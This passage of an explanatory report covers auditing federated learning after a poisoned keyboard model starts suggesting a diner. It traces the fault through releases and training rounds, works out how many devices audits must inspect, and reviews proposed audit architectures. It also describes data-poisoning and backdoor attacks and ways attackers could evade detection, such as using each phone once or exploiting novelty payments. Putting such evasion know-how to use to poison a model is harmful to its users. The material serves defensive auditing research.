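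An investigator first examines a phone that suggests the diner. The model's fingerprint matches release 13, and the phone still suggests the diner when she turns off its own adapter, so the fault is in the released model. She then tests base model B7, which doesn't suggest the diner. This makes the web text a less likely source but doesn't rule it out, since a latent backdoor like those of Yao and colleagues has no visible effect until the model is trained further.

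Next she tries earlier releases. Release 12 offers the diner as its third choice, and release 11 doesn't offer it at all. The phones still hold some text from the period of release 12, so she has them count the phrase and report the totals through secure aggregation. The phrase occurs 9,000 times, and in 8,600 of those cases the user entered it by tapping a suggestion. Release 13 therefore probably learned the phrase mainly from release 12's suggestions. Without the marks that distinguish tapped words from typed ones, the data would look like 9,000 separate recommendations from people who liked the diner.

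She should therefore look for the origin in the run that produced release 12. By testing its saved versions, she finds that the phrase became much more likely in round 1,900, in which 300 phones took part. A proof of aggregation confirms that the operator added up their updates correctly. (If the phrase had crept in over hundreds of rounds, she would have far more phones to consider.)

If the system didn't use secure aggregation and the operator kept the updates, she can compare all 300. Twelve push the model strongly towards the diner. If she can reach those phones and they still have the text, she can ask them to open their batch commitments. An update that doesn't follow from the committed text is false. If a phone contains the phrase ten thousand times, data poisoning is likely, though a faulty app might also have saved one message repeatedly. If the text is ordinary messages from twelve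 regular customers, there may have been no attack.

With secure aggregation, she knows only that the sum of the 300 updates moved towards the diner. If the operator saved subtotals for groups of 100, she can narrow the search to one group, but not further.

| Step back | Individual updates kept | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| From the suggestion to a release | Possible | Possible |
| From the release to its run and base model | Possible | Possible |
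| From the run to a round | Possible if the change was sudden | Possible if the change was sudden |
| From the round to a client | Possible if the poisoned updates stand out | Ends at the group |
| From the client to its text | Only if the phone is reachable and still has the text | Not possible from the sum |
| From the text to a motive | Needs evidence from outside the system | Needs evidence from outside the system |

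In Google's 2026 system, an auditor could trace a problem no further than a list of encrypted uploads. If the participants were hospitals instead of phones, she could ask each hospital to search its own records, though the hospital at fault might lie.

### How many devices to inspect

An auditor can also inspect devices at random without waiting for a complaint. If a share m of the devices is compromised, one inspection misses them with probability 1 − m. The probability that k inspections find at least one is

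1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

For a 95% chance, k has to be roughly 3/m. A compromised share of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 inspections, and 0.01% about 30,000.

The formula assumes that an inspector recognises every compromised device. If the inspector recognises only a share s of them, m × s replaces m:

| Compromised share | Inspector recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
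| 1% | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

An inspection might find altered software, or text that doesn't match its commitment. It would often miss a phone in a content farm, and more inspections won't help if the inspector can't recognise such phones at all.

False alarms matter too. If 0.1% of phones are compromised and an inspector wrongly accuses 0.1% of honest owners, 3,000 inspections produce about three correct accusations and three false ones.

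The sample also has to be random, which is difficult because operators usually can't force people to hand over their phones, and an attacker would refuse. Remote checks would help, but altered software could return false results.

Finding no compromised devices in an audit is weak evidence against a small attack. In the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight clients out of 80,000, or 0.01%, were enough to plant a backdoor when nothing limited the size of updates. An audit of 3,000 of those clients would have only about a 26% chance of including any of the eight. Even an audit that finds compromised devices may miss most of them. If 100 of a million phones are compromised, inspecting 30,000 would find three on average and leave 97 in place.

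The same arithmetic applies to checking updates. If 0.01% of the roughly 900,000 updates in the 2019 keyboard run were false, demanding a full proof of training for 30,000 randomly chosen updates would give the operator a 95% chance of catching at least one false update. The operator would have to choose which updates to check after the phones had committed to them. If phones could produce the proofs, this would be much easier than examining 30,000 phones in person, but it would not detect training done correctly on poisoned text.

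Sampling is hardly worthwhile for a small group of organisations. If one of ten hospitals is compromised, inspecting five gives a 50% chance of finding it, and reaching 95% requires inspecting all ten, which is at least feasible.

### Complete architectures, built and proposed

Some researchers have tried to cover many parts of the audit with one system. *FederatedTrust* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that calculates a trust score for a federated model from more than 30 measures of privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability, accountability and the design of the federation. The researchers ran it inside an existing federated learning framework, in five experiments on handwritten characters and a cybersecurity dataset. The score can help people compare configurations, but a system with good safeguards and a high score could still contain a backdoor.

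In Accountable FL FactSheets, an earlier framework from IBM, project owners, data owners and aggregators log claims about their own part in the training. The log makes later tampering evident, but a claim may already be false when it is logged, so an auditor still has to compare a hospital's entry with the hospital's data.

Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025), in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, propose a much larger system built around a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain so that no single operator can rewrite it. They describe their work as a design, "not an actual implementation". A round would take about two hours:

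1. The system admits phones that pass attestation and have paid a deposit, and fixes the rules for the round.
2. Phones train adapters, mask them and upload them to a public storage network. The ledger stores only a fingerprint of each.
3. A committee adds up the masked adapters and proves that it followed the rules. The worked example has seven members.
4. The committee tests the new model for toxic output, leaks of personal information and unfairness.
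5. If the model passes, the ledger adds it to the model's history and pays the contributors. If it fails, users get their money back and the committee publishes a receipt that states which tests failed.

The handling of rule changes would be particularly useful to an auditor. Operators would have to announce any change to the privacy settings, test thresholds or aggregation method at least five rounds in advance, and each receipt would record the version of the rules in force. An operator could therefore not raise a threshold after seeing a bad result and claim that it had always applied.

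The ledger would also allow selective disclosure, which means revealing one entry and proving that it belongs to a sealed list without revealing the others. This uses a Merkle tree, which combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single fingerprint stands for the whole list. Proving that an entry belongs to a list of 10,000 requires only about 14 other fingerprints.

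Onobhayedo and Oamen have auditors check a sample of at least 100 payments in this way. By the formula above, 100 checks have a 95% chance of finding an error if 3% of payments are wrong, but only about a 10% chance if 0.1% are.

The protection against poisoning is less convincing. The committee is meant to apply a trimmed mean when updates vary too much. But it receives only masked updates, so at best it could trim the subtotals of its seven members. Each subtotal would cover about 1,430 of the 10,000 contributors, and if 1% of contributors were malicious, almost every subtotal would include an attacker.

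The payment scheme may even reward a backdoor. It pays extra for the part of a combined update that points in a new direction. If earlier rounds have already explored the direction (1, 0) and the next update is (3, 4), only (0, 4) is new, and the novelty score is 4/5. This discourages people from submitting the same update twice, but a backdoor can also be new. Onobhayedo and Oamen accept that a novel update may be unhelpful and rely on the committee's tests to reject it. A test for toxic language would not catch a backdoor that makes the model advertise a diner.

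They argue that fake identities would be unprofitable because each needs a deposit of $10 to $50. However, their calculation counts the whole deposit as a cost. If honest-looking accounts eventually get their deposits back, the real cost is much lower. An attacker who wants to poison the model also may not care about profiting from training.

The cost estimates also conflict. The introduction gives the cost of a round with 10,000 contributors as $0.001, while the cost section gives about $2 to $5, most of it for running the committee. Even the higher estimate is only $0.0002 to $0.0005 per contributor, but both come from models of the system rather than measurements. Onobhayedo and Oamen say a trial with thousands of devices is still needed. They cite a 2024 survey of 135 papers on blockchain-based federated learning, which reported that fewer than five systems had progressed from proof of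 concept to sustained operation at meaningful scale.

The parts of an audit are therefore at very different stages:

| Part | State | What an auditor gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | In production | Evidence of a genuine device and app |
| Public log of server programs | In production at Google | A list of programs that may process the uploads |
| Recorder for small devices (ProvLight) | Prototype, tested on small boards | Training steps and settings, as the device reports them |
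| Proofs of bounded updates and correct aggregation | Prototypes | Evidence that the clients or the aggregator followed the rules |
| Proofs of training | Prototypes, too demanding for most phones | Evidence that a model or adapter came from the committed data |
| Trust score (FederatedTrust) | Prototype, tested in simulation | A summary of the system's safeguards |
| Ledger of rounds, rules and payments | Design only | A history that no single operator can rewrite |

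The ledger's evidence about a contributor's data starts with the masked adapter. In the diner example, the investigator could use the ledger to find a round and confirm which rules applied, but it wouldn't help her tell typed words from tapped ones. Recording that difference takes only an extra field in the app's local store, which is far easier to build than a blockchain.

### Would the audit recreate the privacy risk?

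An audit trail could expose the data that federated learning is meant to protect. Suliman and Leith recovered typed words from individual updates, so an archive of updates would be a tempting target for thieves, investigators and the operator's own staff. Even a list of who took part in each round reveals when people were at home with their phones charging.

One reply is to keep commitments instead of data. Each phone would publish a commitment to its batch but keep the text private, and would open the commitment only if an investigator had good cause. At 32 bytes each, commitments for all 900,000 updates in the 2019 run would take up about 29 megabytes, while the updates themselves would take up about 5 terabytes. Each commitment has to include a random number, because if it were a plain fingerprint of the text, anyone could calculate the fingerprint of "see you at Joe's Diner" and check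 whether it matched.

This works only while the phone keeps the text, and an attacker can delete it or refuse to open it. The operator could exclude phones that refuse, but some honest owners will be unable to comply because they have lost or replaced their phones. If the operator alone decides what counts as good cause, users have to trust the operator again. An independent body could approve each request instead, and a public log could show how many it had approved.

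A second reply is to delete records quickly, which limits how much a thief can steal. But people discover backdoors late. Suppose training takes five days, testing and a staged release take three weeks, and the first useful complaint arrives two weeks later. The oldest text is then at least 40 days old, and a phone that deletes text after 30 days no longer has it. In the diner example, the investigator needed even older text, from one release earlier.

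Different records can be kept for different lengths of time. Manifests, test results and saved commitments contain little private information, so an operator could keep them for years. Phones could keep the text for the length of a normal release cycle plus a few weeks. The saved models could be kept for a period between these two, because they can reveal private text. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered sentences from the change between two versions of a model when the groups were small.

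A third reply is to trace faults to groups instead of individuals. An operator could find that the diner came from one subtotal of 100 phones, then retrain without that group's contribution. This would remove 99 honest contributions along with one bad one. The loss hardly matters among millions of phones, but it could exclude most speakers of a rare dialect.

Groups also provide less privacy than they appear to. An operator with totals for a group of 100 phones and for the same group without one of them can subtract to find that phone's contribution. Participation lists can also expose individual phones. Suppose each round draws 300 phones at random from a million, and the diner becomes more likely in two separate rounds. On average, only 0.09 phones would be in both rounds by chance, so any phone in both is an obvious suspect, even though secure aggregation hid its updates. An investigator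 could use the lists to find an attacker this way, though an attacker with enough phones could avoid detection by using each only once. A dishonest operator could use the same lists to follow an ordinary user.

For phones, the strongest case is for keeping records that don't contain users' text: release manifests, public rules, repeatable tests, commitments, and release numbers that stay on the device. These would have let the investigator find the right run and round. The case for keeping individual updates is much weaker, because keeping them puts every user at risk and may still not identify the attacker.

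Hospitals already keep their patients' records, so an audit need not create a new copy. A contract could require each hospital to preserve the batches it trained on and let an inspector examine them on site or through a remote connection, which Article 74 allows. The contract matters because that article places the duty to provide access on the model's developer, who can't grant access to another organisation's files.
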